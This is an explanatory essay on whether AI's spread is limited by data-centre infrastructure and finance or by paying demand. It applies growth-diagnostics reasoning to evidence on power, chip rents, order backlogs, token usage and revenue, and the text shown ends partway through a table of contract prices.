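# Is AI held back by infrastructure or by demand, and who should pay to build it?

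## What the claim says and what makes a constraint binding

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, large industrial buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Developers need the chips to train a model and then to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Computing capacity, or compute, means chips that are installed, powered and connected in a data centre. Spending on compute is very large even by the standards of earlier infrastructure booms. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the projected American build-out from 2025 to 2032 at roughly 2.8% of national output a year, compared with about 2.4% for the railroads between 1865 and 1890.

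Many companies, investors and economists say that the supply of this capacity, rather than demand for AI, now limits how fast AI spreads. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance economist at Columbia University, writes that capital, power and specialised infrastructure have replaced software and demand as the main limits on deployment. *AI infrastructure*, a London Business School briefing page, calls physical infrastructure "the binding constraint" on how fast AI can scale, and adds that the need for capital is growing faster than the mechanisms that supply it. The strongest version of the claim is that capital markets will not fund enough capacity, so large technology companies, chip suppliers or governments should pay for it.

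That conclusion needs five premises.

1. At prices that cover the cost of supply, customers want more computing capacity than exists.
2. Physical inputs such as power, buildings and chips keep suppliers from meeting that demand.
3. Money can relax those physical limits soon enough to matter.
4. Capital markets, left alone, provide less money than the build-out merits.
5. Technology companies, chip suppliers or governments can make up the difference at a cost below the benefit.

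Someone can accept that power is short but deny that more money would fix it. If they are right, cheaper finance mostly enriches whoever already owns a site with a grid connection. The premise about capital markets also needs a standard for "too little". Every builder would like cheaper finance, and the market isn't failing when a lender refuses a bad project. The claim holds only if some projects whose benefits exceed their costs still go unfunded. Van Nieuwerburgh accepts that capital, power and equipment limit deployment, but he does not claim that worthwhile projects go unfunded. Much of his paper is about the debt and hidden risk in the finance that has already arrived.

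### What a data centre contains and who is involved

Most of an AI data centre's value is in its racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. The servers contain graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many calculations in parallel. A rack of conventional servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a rack of 72 recent GPUs from Nvidia, the leading chip designer, can draw more than 100 kilowatts. Air can't remove enough heat at that density, so operators pipe liquid to the chips. Fast network links connect the racks, and substations and high-voltage lines stand outside. A campus of 200 megawatts (MW) holds about two thousand such racks and uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, but its use is almost constant around the clock.

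In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) sort the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers and AI labs. Suppliers such as Nvidia and Broadcom design the chips. Factories in Asia, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan and Samsung's in South Korea, make most of them, and firms such as Dell assemble them into servers. Hyperscalers, the few very large cloud and internet companies, own data centres around the world. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 65% of the global cloud market. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the models. They rent most of their computing capacity, by the GPU-hour or under long contracts, and sell access to the models by subscription or by the amount of text processed. The groups overlap a good deal. Google, for example, co-designs chips, runs data centres and trains models.

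Another group is the neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out AI chips. A developer may construct the building and lease it to a hyperscaler or a neocloud. The local utility connects the site and usually supplies its electricity. Lenders include banks, bondholders and private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system.

A lab may therefore own no part of the data centre it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, could not support borrowing on this scale alone. When such a lab gets its capacity through a hyperscaler, it is in effect paying to use the hyperscaler's creditworthiness.

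### What a 200 MW campus costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of one 200 MW campus. The facility itself costs roughly $11 million per MW, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion. For the computing equipment, he assumes that 70% of the capacity, or 140 MW, serves AI training at $40 million per MW, which adds $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt (GW, 1,000 MW).

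The 70% matters because the estimate includes no equipment for the other 60 MW. Filling those at the same price would add $2.4 billion and raise the figure from $41 billion to $53 billion per GW. The $41 billion is therefore a rough figure, and comparing it with other published costs per gigawatt is safe only where both count the same things.

Two-thirds of the money goes to computing equipment and only 5% to power infrastructure, but without the power infrastructure the other 95% produces nothing. An input's share of spending doesn't show how much its absence limits output, so economists use a different measure for that.

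### Binding constraints and shadow prices

Development economics did much to popularize the phrase "binding constraint" in policy debates. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked why some poor countries had reformed widely and still grew slowly. They suggested that the reforms had removed real obstacles, but not the ones limiting growth at the time.

Their formal version starts from distortions, meaning gaps between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who decide on it. Write *τⱼ* for the distortion in activity *j* and *u* for the welfare of the average person. The effect of a small change in the distortion is

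du/d*τⱼ* = −*λⱼ* + Σᵢ *λᵢ* ∂(*μᵢˢ* − *μᵢᵖ*)/∂*τⱼ*

Here *μᵢˢ* and *μᵢᵖ* are the social and private values of activity *i*. *λⱼ* is the direct gain from slightly reducing distortion *j*, and it is zero where the constraint does not bind. The sum adds up the side effects on every other distorted activity, which may help or hurt. Since nobody can estimate all those side effects, Hausmann and colleagues advise reformers to look for the largest *λ*, which may not belong to the largest distortion. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing heavily but gain almost nothing from repealing the tax if its firms have few projects worth borrowing for.

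The multiplier *λ* is a shadow price, which Oxford Policy Management's *Why do we need diagnostics?* defines as how much the objective changes when the constrained input changes. For AI infrastructure, the simplest objective is the number of gigawatts in operation. A binding constraint is then an input that would raise that number now if there were more of it, while more of the other inputs would not.

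Suppose that a gigawatt of computing capacity needs all its inputs in fixed proportions, and that over some period the industry can obtain these amounts:

| Input | Enough for | Left over | Gain from 1 GW more of this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 7 GW | none | 1 GW |
| Chips | 8 GW | 1 GW | none |
| Funds | 9 GW | 2 GW | none |
| Power | 10 GW | 3 GW | none |
| Paying demand | 12 GW | 5 GW | none |

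Output equals the smallest of the five numbers, which is 7 GW. Customers would pay for 5 GW more than they get, so the first two premises hold. But extra funds would not raise output, because enough money for 2 GW is already idle for lack of buildings to spend it on. Funds start to limit output only once buildings and chips have both reached 9 GW.

A problem arises when buildings reach 8 GW. Buildings and chips then run out together, so more of either alone yields nothing, while more of both yields a good deal. In *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, a review of such methods, Lippolis (2022) notes an objection of this kind from the economist Francisco Rodriguez, who asked why a government should tackle one constraint completely when it could halve two.

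The same table separates a binding constraint from three things that people often mistake for one. Chips are in short supply in the table, since buyers want 12 GW worth and suppliers have 8, but they aren't the binding constraint, because an extra chip would go unused. Growth can also cause shortages that do little to stop it. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, point to Tanzania, whose economy grew by more than 7% a year when only 24% of its people had electricity.

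High cost is different from a shortage. Chips take most of the budget, but a builder that can buy as many as it wants at the going price faces no limit on quantity. The expense may still reduce how much customers will buy at prices that cover it.

A delayed grid connection constrains a project only until the connection arrives. Suppose the equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has a useful life of five years and arrives a year before the grid connection. A fifth of its value would be wasted, about $1.1 billion, which is nearly three times the cost of the power infrastructure. The builder would pay a lot to be connected earlier but wouldn't pay for a second connection.

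### When money can buy a substitute

Fixed proportions are a strong assumption, because builders who cannot get power from the grid can sometimes spend money on their own generators instead.

Suppose two numbers in the table are exchanged, so that the grid can supply 7 GW and there are buildings for 10. At $41 billion per GW, funds for 9 GW come to $369 billion. The first 7 GW use $287 billion, and the other $82 billion sits idle because the grid can supply no more power. If builders can buy on-site generation for an extra $4 billion per GW, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, an eighth gigawatt costs $45 billion. They can afford it, so they build it. They then run out of chips, with $37 billion unspent.

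If there were enough chips for 10 GW, the whole $82 billion would be spent and total output would reach about 8.8 GW. Funds would then be the binding constraint, and another $45 billion would buy another gigawatt, whereas without the generators it would have bought no more output. The case for more finance therefore depends on whether money can relax physical limits, and that may differ for power, buildings and chips.

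Two qualifications apply even where a substitute exists. First, capacity with its own generators costs about a tenth more in this example, and some of the 12 GW of demand may disappear at the higher price. Second, generator production is limited too. If every builder orders at once and the factories cannot expand, extra money raises the price of generators and hardly adds to their number. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) uses supply and demand curves to show the general point that when supply is the constraint, increasing demand raises the price but barely changes the quantity.

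### How to recognise a binding constraint

No table of inputs exists for a real industry, so analysts have to identify the binding constraint from its symptoms. Hausmann and colleagues showed how to do this by comparing Brazil with El Salvador around 2000. Both countries saved and invested little, and a shortage of funds seemed a natural explanation for both.

Brazil's interest rates were consistent with a shortage of finance. The overnight rate, after inflation, exceeded 30% in 1998, and the country paid about 12 percentage points more than the US government to borrow abroad. The economy grew when foreign money became easier to get and slowed when it became scarce. El Salvador, by contrast, had an investment-grade credit rating and some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America. Its banks had more money than borrowers at home wanted and were lending it in neighbouring countries. Salvadorans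 abroad then began sending home far more money, which provided a fair natural experiment, and investment did not change. The country lacked worthwhile projects, so more funds would have added little.

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) later turned this reasoning into a general method. In Lippolis's summary, an input is probably a binding constraint if its shadow price is high, if output changes when the input becomes easier or harder to get, and if people spend effort and money to get around the limit. Another sign is that those who need little of the input do better than those who need a lot.

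None of these signs is conclusive alone. McCulloch and Zileviciute reviewed 55 country studies that used the method. More than 40% named electricity as a binding constraint, but a high electricity price was not a reliable sign of one. Efforts to get around a limit can also mislead. Meta financed Hyperion, a data centre of about 2 GW, through a special purpose vehicle, a company created for one transaction that holds the project's debt apart from its sponsor's. The vehicle borrowed $27 billion at 6.58%. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this was at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid in its own name, or over $5 billion across the life of the bond. He thinks Meta accepted the extra cost to keep debt off its balance sheet and protect its share price, which would mean that Meta set the limit itself. There is no sign that lenders had turned it away.

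Lippolis also reports a criticism by the economists Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf that the method cannot handle cases where supply of an input and demand for it are both lacking. This could be a problem for AI. If lenders became cautious just as builders lost confidence in their customers, interest rates might hardly move, so they would not show that the supply of funds and the demand for them had both fallen.

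### A constraint that differs between firms

In the autumn of 2026 several executives said that capital had become the scarce input. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called demand for neoclouds "off the charts" and said capital was scarce (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*). Ma also cites Bank of America analysts, who found that capital was still ample for firms with investment-grade ratings and for projects with a supplier's guarantee. Both views can be right, because capital can be scarce for some borrowers and ample for others.

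For example, a hyperscaler with powered sites for 5 GW and funds for 8 GW can build 5 GW, and a neocloud with sites for 3 GW and funds for 1 GW can build 1 GW, for a total of 6 GW. Adding up the industry's inputs gives sites for 8 GW and funds for 9 GW, which wrongly suggests that sites are the constraint and that the industry will build 8 GW. Funds for another gigawatt would add nothing at the hyperscaler but a full gigawatt at the neocloud. If there are only enough chips for 6 GW in all, however, more funds would let the neocloud outbid the hyperscaler for chips without raising the total. A firm can therefore be short of funds even when the industry is not.

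The hyperscaler in the example also has an obvious reason to lease the neocloud's idle sites, and a signed lease would attract lenders. The gap lasts only where something prevents that deal.

Neoclouds pay high rates to borrow. *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) reports yields above 15% on CoreWeave's bonds in October. But part of that yield compensates lenders for the risk of default. If they expect to lose eight cents on the dollar each year, a 15% yield leaves them with about 7%, close to what Meta's vehicle pays. A high yield may therefore mean that good projects are going without money, or that lenders have priced risky ones correctly.

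Plenty of effort is going into getting around the limit, most of it by Nvidia. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens the company to a central bank for neoclouds. Parekh says the sum includes promises to pay landlords if tenants default. Nvidia also sells the neoclouds their chips, so it has a motive to help them whether or not funding is the binding constraint on the industry as a whole.

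The most telling evidence would be how output responds to funding. *Neoclouds Secure Record Funds as Nvidia's Huang Says More Investment Is Required* (Robbins, 2026) shows that neoclouds did receive large sums. A proper test would compare how many gigawatts funded and unfunded neoclouds then opened, and would adjust for investors and suppliers picking the firms with the best sites.

### A constraint that moves within a year

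Location complicates the claim much as ownership does. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh called electricity infrastructure the binding constraint "in many locations", so it may not have been binding in others. By October the discussion had turned to money, and Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear among the lenders who finance the build-out.

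Within six weeks, Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, shifted his emphasis from sites and supplies to capital. On 2 September he told analysts that his company could ship "significantly more" chips but that he doubted whether customers would deploy them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). His forecast reflected the availability of sites and unsteady supplies. On 12 October he said that capital would be the biggest constraint, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. 李's *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒*, a Chinese account of the same speech, gives his reasons. He expected the shortage of silicon wafers to ease in 2028 or 2029 and the shortage of power to ease as new plants opened, but he thought the shortage of capital would be harder to fix.

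The two statements need not conflict. Sites may limit what goes into operation this year while money limits what builders can start for later years. Tan also expected demand for computing to exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030, so he was not saying that the physical shortages were ending. He and Huang both sell chips, so they benefit when customers have more money to spend.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that worldwide issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. This could mean that lenders withdrew or that builders needed less money. Rodrik distinguishes the two by looking at the price of borrowing. If builders had lost interest, borrowing should have become cheaper. It became more expensive for the neoclouds, which suggests that the lenders withdrew first.

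Why they moved matters more but is harder to establish. If lenders have reached their limit on exposure to one industry, they may be turning away sound projects, as the premise about capital markets requires. If lenders instead doubt that AI services will earn enough to repay the debt, they see a problem with paying demand. The bond market would look nearly the same in both cases, but more money would help only in the first.

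Output also cannot settle the question quickly, because construction takes time. The capacity that opened in late 2026 used money raised well before the market turned. A shortage of funds in September would show up first in cancelled or postponed projects.

Hausmann and colleagues expected constraints to shift in this way. The Dominican Republic grew fast through the 1990s on tourism, export factories and money sent home by emigrants. Its weak institutions did little harm at first, but its banks expanded faster than the country could regulate them, and the crisis that followed added losses of more than 20% of national output to the public debt. Lippolis doubts that growth diagnostics, or any other method, can predict which constraint will bind later. Whoever finances a power plant or a chip factory has to make that prediction anyway, because it won't open until years later, when the shortages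 may be different.

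## Whether paying demand exceeds the supply of computing capacity

The claim assumes that customers would buy more computing capacity than exists, at prices that cover the cost of supplying it. People in the industry use "demand" for several quantities, some of which provide little evidence about whether this is true.

Much AI use is free. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 95% of them paid nothing, according to Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025). Paid use today is much smaller, and it counts as effective demand only if the price covers the cost of supply, which excludes subscriptions sold at a loss. Companies also order capacity for sales they hope to make later. By August 2026 OpenAI had committed to about $750 billion of computing through 2030, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review of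 42 companies' disclosures by the data vendor SEC-API.

Demand for chips comes from demand for AI services. A company that buys an AI coding tool pays the tool's maker, which pays an AI lab, which pays a cloud provider, which buys chips from Nvidia. Because a data centre takes years to build, everyone along this chain has to guess what the final customers will want later, and if they guess too high, somebody is left with idle chips.

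Where rents for computing capacity can rise freely, there is no permanent queue, because they rise until enough buyers drop out. It is therefore more useful to say that paying demand exceeds supply when customers pay more for capacity than the full cost of adding it.

### Rents on chips

Rents are the most direct evidence, especially rents on old chips. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, has become more expensive to rent, even though newer chips do the same work for less, which should make old chips cheaper every year. Nvidia puts the rent on a one-year contract at about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. It puts the median price without a long commitment at roughly $2.00 in October and $2.70 in June.

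Nvidia published these figures to persuade investors that its chips hold their value, but independent indices moved in the same direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October, while the median of 36 advertised offers that week was $3.53. Comparing last year's transaction prices with this year's advertised prices would therefore exaggerate the rise.

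At $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in about $24,000 a year, and Storm gives its purchase price as roughly $25,000. The owner also has to pay for the building, network and power, but a four-year-old design earning nearly its original price in a year is a sign of scarcity.

Rents on newer chips rose faster in the autumn. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese news brief of 4 December, cites figures from the index provider Ornn showing that the rent for a B200, a chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a milder increase. In November alone, rents outside the hyperscalers rose 4.4% for the A100 of 2020, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

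Reports from late November suggest the opposite. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Parekh writes that Anthropic handed back chips and that SpaceX cut its rents on Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. If $11 is an hourly rent for a comparable chip, SpaceX still charges more than Ornn's average. Policy may explain part of the excess. Parekh points to new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which may free capacity for American labs. CFi.CN attributes a small, one-off fall in on-demand rents to a change in regulation.

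Unsold servers are also weaker evidence of a glut than they seem, because a server adds no computing capacity until it is running in a data centre. CFi.CN mentions a worry that chip supply could outgrow the data centres able to house it. A shortage of sites would leave servers unsold while raising the rent on chips already running. Falling rents on running chips would be stronger evidence of a glut. The November indices had not fallen, but they could easily fail to reflect a few weak weeks at the end of a month.

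### Vacancy, backlogs and duplicate orders

About 1% of data-centre space in North America is vacant, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*. Cawley (2026) reported in late November, in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*, that vacancy was still falling worldwide. The landlord Digital Realty raised rents on renewed leases by 25.4% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.0% in the previous quarter.

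Vacancy figures count leased space as full even if the tenant has installed nothing there. Equinix, another landlord, has a record amount of sold space that customers have yet to fill. Usage figures are better evidence of demand. Oracle ran its GPUs at 97.9% usage in the quarter it reported in September and renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026).

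Companies also say they cannot meet all the demand. In SEC-API's review, 30 of the 42 companies named a limit on supply or capacity, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said there was "just nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". Executives who are spending hundreds of billions of dollars have a reason to say this. Only five companies, including Microsoft, said it in a written filing, where a careless statement carries more legal risk. At most six of the 30 are large buyers of computing. Most of the others make memory, chips or equipment, and their shortages show that orders are large, but not that anyone will pay for the resulting AI services.

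The investment bank Jefferies estimates that 8.9 GW of data centres opened in 2025 against demand for 21.1 GW, according to ANI's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026). Jefferies puts the total shortfall for 2021 to 2025 at 20.4 GW, more than half of which arose in 2025. But nobody can observe unmet demand directly, so any estimate has to rely on plans and orders, which companies revise.

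Order backlogs are firmer evidence of paying demand, since customers have signed contracts. SEC-API puts the total at $2.33 trillion, the sum of its figures for Microsoft ($678 billion), Oracle ($638 billion), Alphabet ($519.5 billion) and Amazon ($496 billion). The total includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and much of it will not become revenue soon. Only 12% of Oracle's backlog turns into revenue within a year.

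A few customers account for a large part of these orders. Three customers provide 72% of CoreWeave's revenue. OpenAI's $750 billion equals about a third of the four companies' $2.33 trillion, though some of it lies with other companies. In December 2025, Storm put OpenAI's plans at $1.4 trillion. The two OpenAI figures may cover different periods, but they show how much an announced plan can differ from a commitment. OpenAI also has to find the money. Ma reports that it cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion.

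Backlogs can count the same demand twice. Microsoft rents 200 MW from IREN, a neocloud, under a contract worth $9.7 billion. IREN's backlog includes that contract, and Microsoft's backlog may already include contracts with the customers it will serve using that capacity. Adding the backlogs of labs' suppliers to those of the suppliers' own suppliers therefore inflates the total.

Buyers who fear a shortage may also place duplicate orders. A lab that needs one data centre can ask five providers for it. Forss (2026) argues in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment for this sort of reason. Thoelcke repeats a television presenter's account that CoreWeave's chief executive called the company ten times oversubscribed for 2027. That figure probably includes many requests that the same customers also made to other providers. The chief executive's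 own statement to analysts, that CoreWeave was "largely sold out through 2027", is less likely to reflect duplicate orders, because a customer who signs two contracts has to pay for both.

Some customers seem to have rented more computing capacity than they need. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say that AI start-ups are quietly offloading rented servers. This doesn't show that total demand is falling, because another company may take the servers at once, and at a higher rent. But it does show that a signed contract reflects what the buyer expected to need when it signed.

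### Use of AI services and what it costs

Token counts come closer to final demand. A token is a piece of text about the length of a word or less, and AI companies charge software developers by the token. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to models from nearly every lab. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed its weekly token volumes from archived web pages. Volume grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, a nearly 14,000-fold increase.

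Zhang and colleagues found that list prices fell by 71% a year over the same period when capability, speed and other features were held constant. The labs rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release new ones that do more for the money, and buyers switch to them. Because buyers also move up to better models, the average price they paid fell by only 17% a year. Spending therefore grew as well, with revenue on the platform rising about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year on sale.

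These numbers should be discounted for two reasons. First, OpenRouter's buyers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and half of the tokens it classifies by use go to programming. Its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the labs' own consumer products. Zhang and colleagues found that token volume on the platform grew no faster than at Google, but its revenue grew faster than the largest developers' revenue. Second, models now use many more tokens per request. Storm cites an estimate that a typical business query took fewer than 220 tokens in 2021 and about 22,000 in 2025, because newer models work through intermediate steps before answering. Each of those tokens requires computing, so token counts track the load on chips fairly well, but they overstate the growth in what customers receive.

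Rising use at falling prices doesn't show a shortage by itself, since any product sells more when it gets cheaper. What is odd about 2026 is that chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions, as Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out. A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose a chip rents for *r* dollars an hour and produces *a* tokens an hour. If competition removes any profit and chips are the only cost, the price of a token is *p* = *r*/*a*. Suppose also that customers buy *T* = *kp*^(−*ε*) tokens, where *k* is the size of the market and *ε*, the elasticity, measures how strongly they respond to price. The number of chips they need is

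*C* = *T*/*a* = *k* *r*^(−*ε*) *a*^(*ε*−1)

When the elasticity of demand for tokens, *ε*, is greater than 1, making chips more productive increases demand for chips. If chip rents stay the same, doubling the tokens per chip raises demand for chips by 41% at an elasticity of 1.5 and cuts it by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5. If the supply of chips is fixed and the elasticity is above 1, higher productivity makes tokens cheaper and chips more expensive.

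November's data narrowly fit the first case. EconoTimes reports that paid token use rose 79% from October while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose 8%, compared with 40% in October. If the lower price alone caused the extra use, the elasticity was about 1.2. One month of data can't establish that, since demand may have grown for other reasons. Part of the fall in price also came from customers switching to cheap models from Tencent and DeepSeek, which probably need less computing per token.

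With B200 rents up 10.9% and token prices down 39%, a company that rents these chips and sells tokens would need about 80% more tokens from each chip to keep its margin. Switching to smaller models could provide some of that increase. Otherwise the company is selling at a loss, which raises the objection that much paid use exists only because investors subsidise it.

OpenAI is the best-known example. Storm relies on calculations by the writer Ed Zitron and the *Financial Times*, which started from the share of OpenAI's revenue that Microsoft receives. Over seven quarters to September 2025, OpenAI appeared to spend more than $12.4 billion with Microsoft on inference and to take in at least $6.8 billion. Microsoft said the numbers were not quite right but didn't correct them. If they are right, OpenAI would have had to charge its customers 82% more to cover that bill, and some would have left.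 But the bill probably includes inference for free users, so the shortfall may come from the large amount of computing that OpenAI gives away, even if each paying customer covers the cost of their own use.

Suppliers' money also supports some demand, since Nvidia invests in and guarantees companies that buy its chips. Nvidia says that outside lenders judge each project independently and that its support covers at most 25% of a project. But even lenders who judge independently may lend more readily when Nvidia backs a project, so some of today's rents for computing capacity might be lower without that backing.

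### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is harder to inflate than orders or tokens. The usual measure for AI labs is the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI expected about $13 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic alone had a run rate of $65 billion, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*. A run rate assumes that customers stay, and it does not measure profit. Still, $65 billion a year is far too much to come only from customers who are curious or experimenting.

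Revenue has also risen at the companies that own the chips. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, and Oracle's quarterly revenue from cloud infrastructure rose 121% to $7.39 billion. Some of this revenue is money that AI labs received from customers and investors and then spent on computing capacity.

Evidence from ordinary companies is less encouraging. In January Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, said that adoption depended on how ready a company's staff and processes were, and placed AI in the "Trough of Disillusionment", the stage at which early enthusiasm fades. In May Gartner (2026) added that organisations had limited interest in using AI for disruptive change and preferred small projects that improved efficiency, though their technology chiefs struggled to prove that these paid off. It also expected companies to begin spending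 seriously in 2026. These are the judgements of analysts who advise such companies, and they are better evidence of companies' attitudes than of how much they spend.

Revenue can grow fast while adoption is slow if a few uses account for most of the spending. Programming's share of OpenRouter's traffic suggests that this is the case. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) also find that the evidence differs by layer of the industry. Large infrastructure suppliers have actual revenue and high margins, while many application start-ups have thin profits. Narrow demand increases the risk for data-centre builders. Growth could continue for years if demand spreads from programming to other work, or it could slow once most programmers have the tools.

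Competition between labs adds a risk for some data centre owners. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its initial ramp-up, mostly to newer models from rivals. This does little harm to total demand for computing, because the rivals need chips too, but it matters a lot to an owner whose only tenant is the lab that fell behind.

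### What revenue has to cover

For a data centre to pay, the owner's revenue *R* each year has to satisfy, on average,

*R* ≥ *O* + *D* + *iK*

where *O* is running costs such as electricity and staff, *D* is depreciation, the yearly loss in value of the chips and buildings, *K* is the capital still invested and *i* is the return that investors require. Wang and Chen stress that the answer depends on how long the equipment lasts, how fully customers use it and what they are willing to pay.

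In October, Gartner (2026) estimated that the owners of AI data centres, taken together, need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

Much depends on how Gartner divides the revenue. It assigns no more than 30% of AI revenue to the owners of the infrastructure and the rest to companies that sell models, applications and services. Hong gives total AI revenue as $4.4 trillion "by 2030", but 30% of that is only $1.3 trillion. The figures are consistent if $4.4 trillion is the revenue for 2030 alone and the cumulative total is about $12 trillion. If the owners received half of that total, they would have about $6 trillion. Labs now pass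 much more than 30% of their revenue to infrastructure owners, and by Storm's figures OpenAI passed on more than its entire revenue. That can't last, but the right share to assume for the next few years may well be above 30%.

The end date matters as much, because Gartner counts all capital spending from 2025 to 2030 against revenue received by 2030, and chips installed in 2030 will have brought in almost no revenue by then. It forecasts $7.5 trillion of spending over the period, rising towards $2 trillion a year. Suppose the owners spend $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026, and then $1.1, $1.3, $1.6 and $2.0 trillion, which roughly matches Gartner's totals. If everything loses its value evenly over five years, depreciation through 2030 is $3.5 trillion, and a 12% return on the capital still invested adds $1.4 trillion. The owners then need $4.9 trillion plus running costs, instead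 of $8.5 trillion. Against expected revenue of $3.6 trillion, the gap shrinks to $1.3 trillion plus running costs. Gartner itself doesn't expect the owners to earn 12% before the end of 2032.

Gartner's estimate also assumes that the spending goes ahead. Thoelcke reports that in November Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said builders might spend $3 to $4 trillion by 2030, rather than the $7 trillion she had expected. If builders spent half as much, they would need roughly half the revenue. Even on Gartner's strict test, that would be $4.25 trillion, which is not far above $3.6 trillion. The estimate is therefore evidence that the industry plans more capacity than customers will pay for, but it doesn't show that the industry has already built too much.

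### Storm's case that the investment cannot pay

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in December 2025 that "there is no world" in which the spending pays off. He collected several estimates of the revenue required. In one, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue 76-fold, from $13 billion in 2025 to $983 billion in 2030. The consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and expected it to fall $800 billion short. JPMorgan estimated that a 10% return would require $650 billion a year.

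He then argued that neither lower costs nor higher prices would close the gap. The cost of a token had fallen by about 98% in under three years, but models used so many more tokens that total inference costs kept rising. Customers wouldn't pay much more for services he considered rather modest, and Chinese competition would push prices down. The chips might also become obsolete within two or three years, before they had paid for themselves.

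Storm's revenue forecast has held up badly in the year since then. Anthropic alone has a run rate of $65 billion, which is five times what OpenAI expected for all of 2025 and a tenth of JPMorgan's $650 billion. Storm also underestimated how many people were already paying. He writes that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, "~4 million", had subscriptions, but 5% of 800 million is 40 million. At $20 a month, 40 million subscribers would bring in $9.6 billion a year, about three times the amount he attributes to ChatGPT's paying users.

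The chips have lasted longer than he feared. Thoelcke reports that prices for CoreWeave's older chips, from Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations, rose 30% to 50% in a single quarter, and CoreWeave has rented out a 2020 chip under a contract that runs into 2029. But the chips have lasted partly because customers take whatever works when capacity is scarce. If capacity became plentiful, they would give up the old chips first, because those use more electricity for the same output.

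Storm's argument about costs has held up better. Token prices did fall, partly because of Chinese models, while rents rose. Anthropic's run rate doesn't show whether it earns more than it spends on computing, and OpenAI's smaller funding round suggests that investors have become less willing to cover its losses. Paying demand has grown much faster than Storm thought possible, but it is unclear whether it will grow enough to pay for the capacity planned for 2030.

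### Why capacity can be sold out while later demand is uncertain

Contracts of different lengths give some idea of what buyers and sellers expect. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared prices per megawatt of capacity.

| How long the buyer is bound | Contract | Price per MW a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about $40 million |
| Initial period, then 90 days' notice | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | $22–50 million |
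| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | over $20 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 million |
| 5 years | Average at the neocloud Nscale | $13.45 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million |

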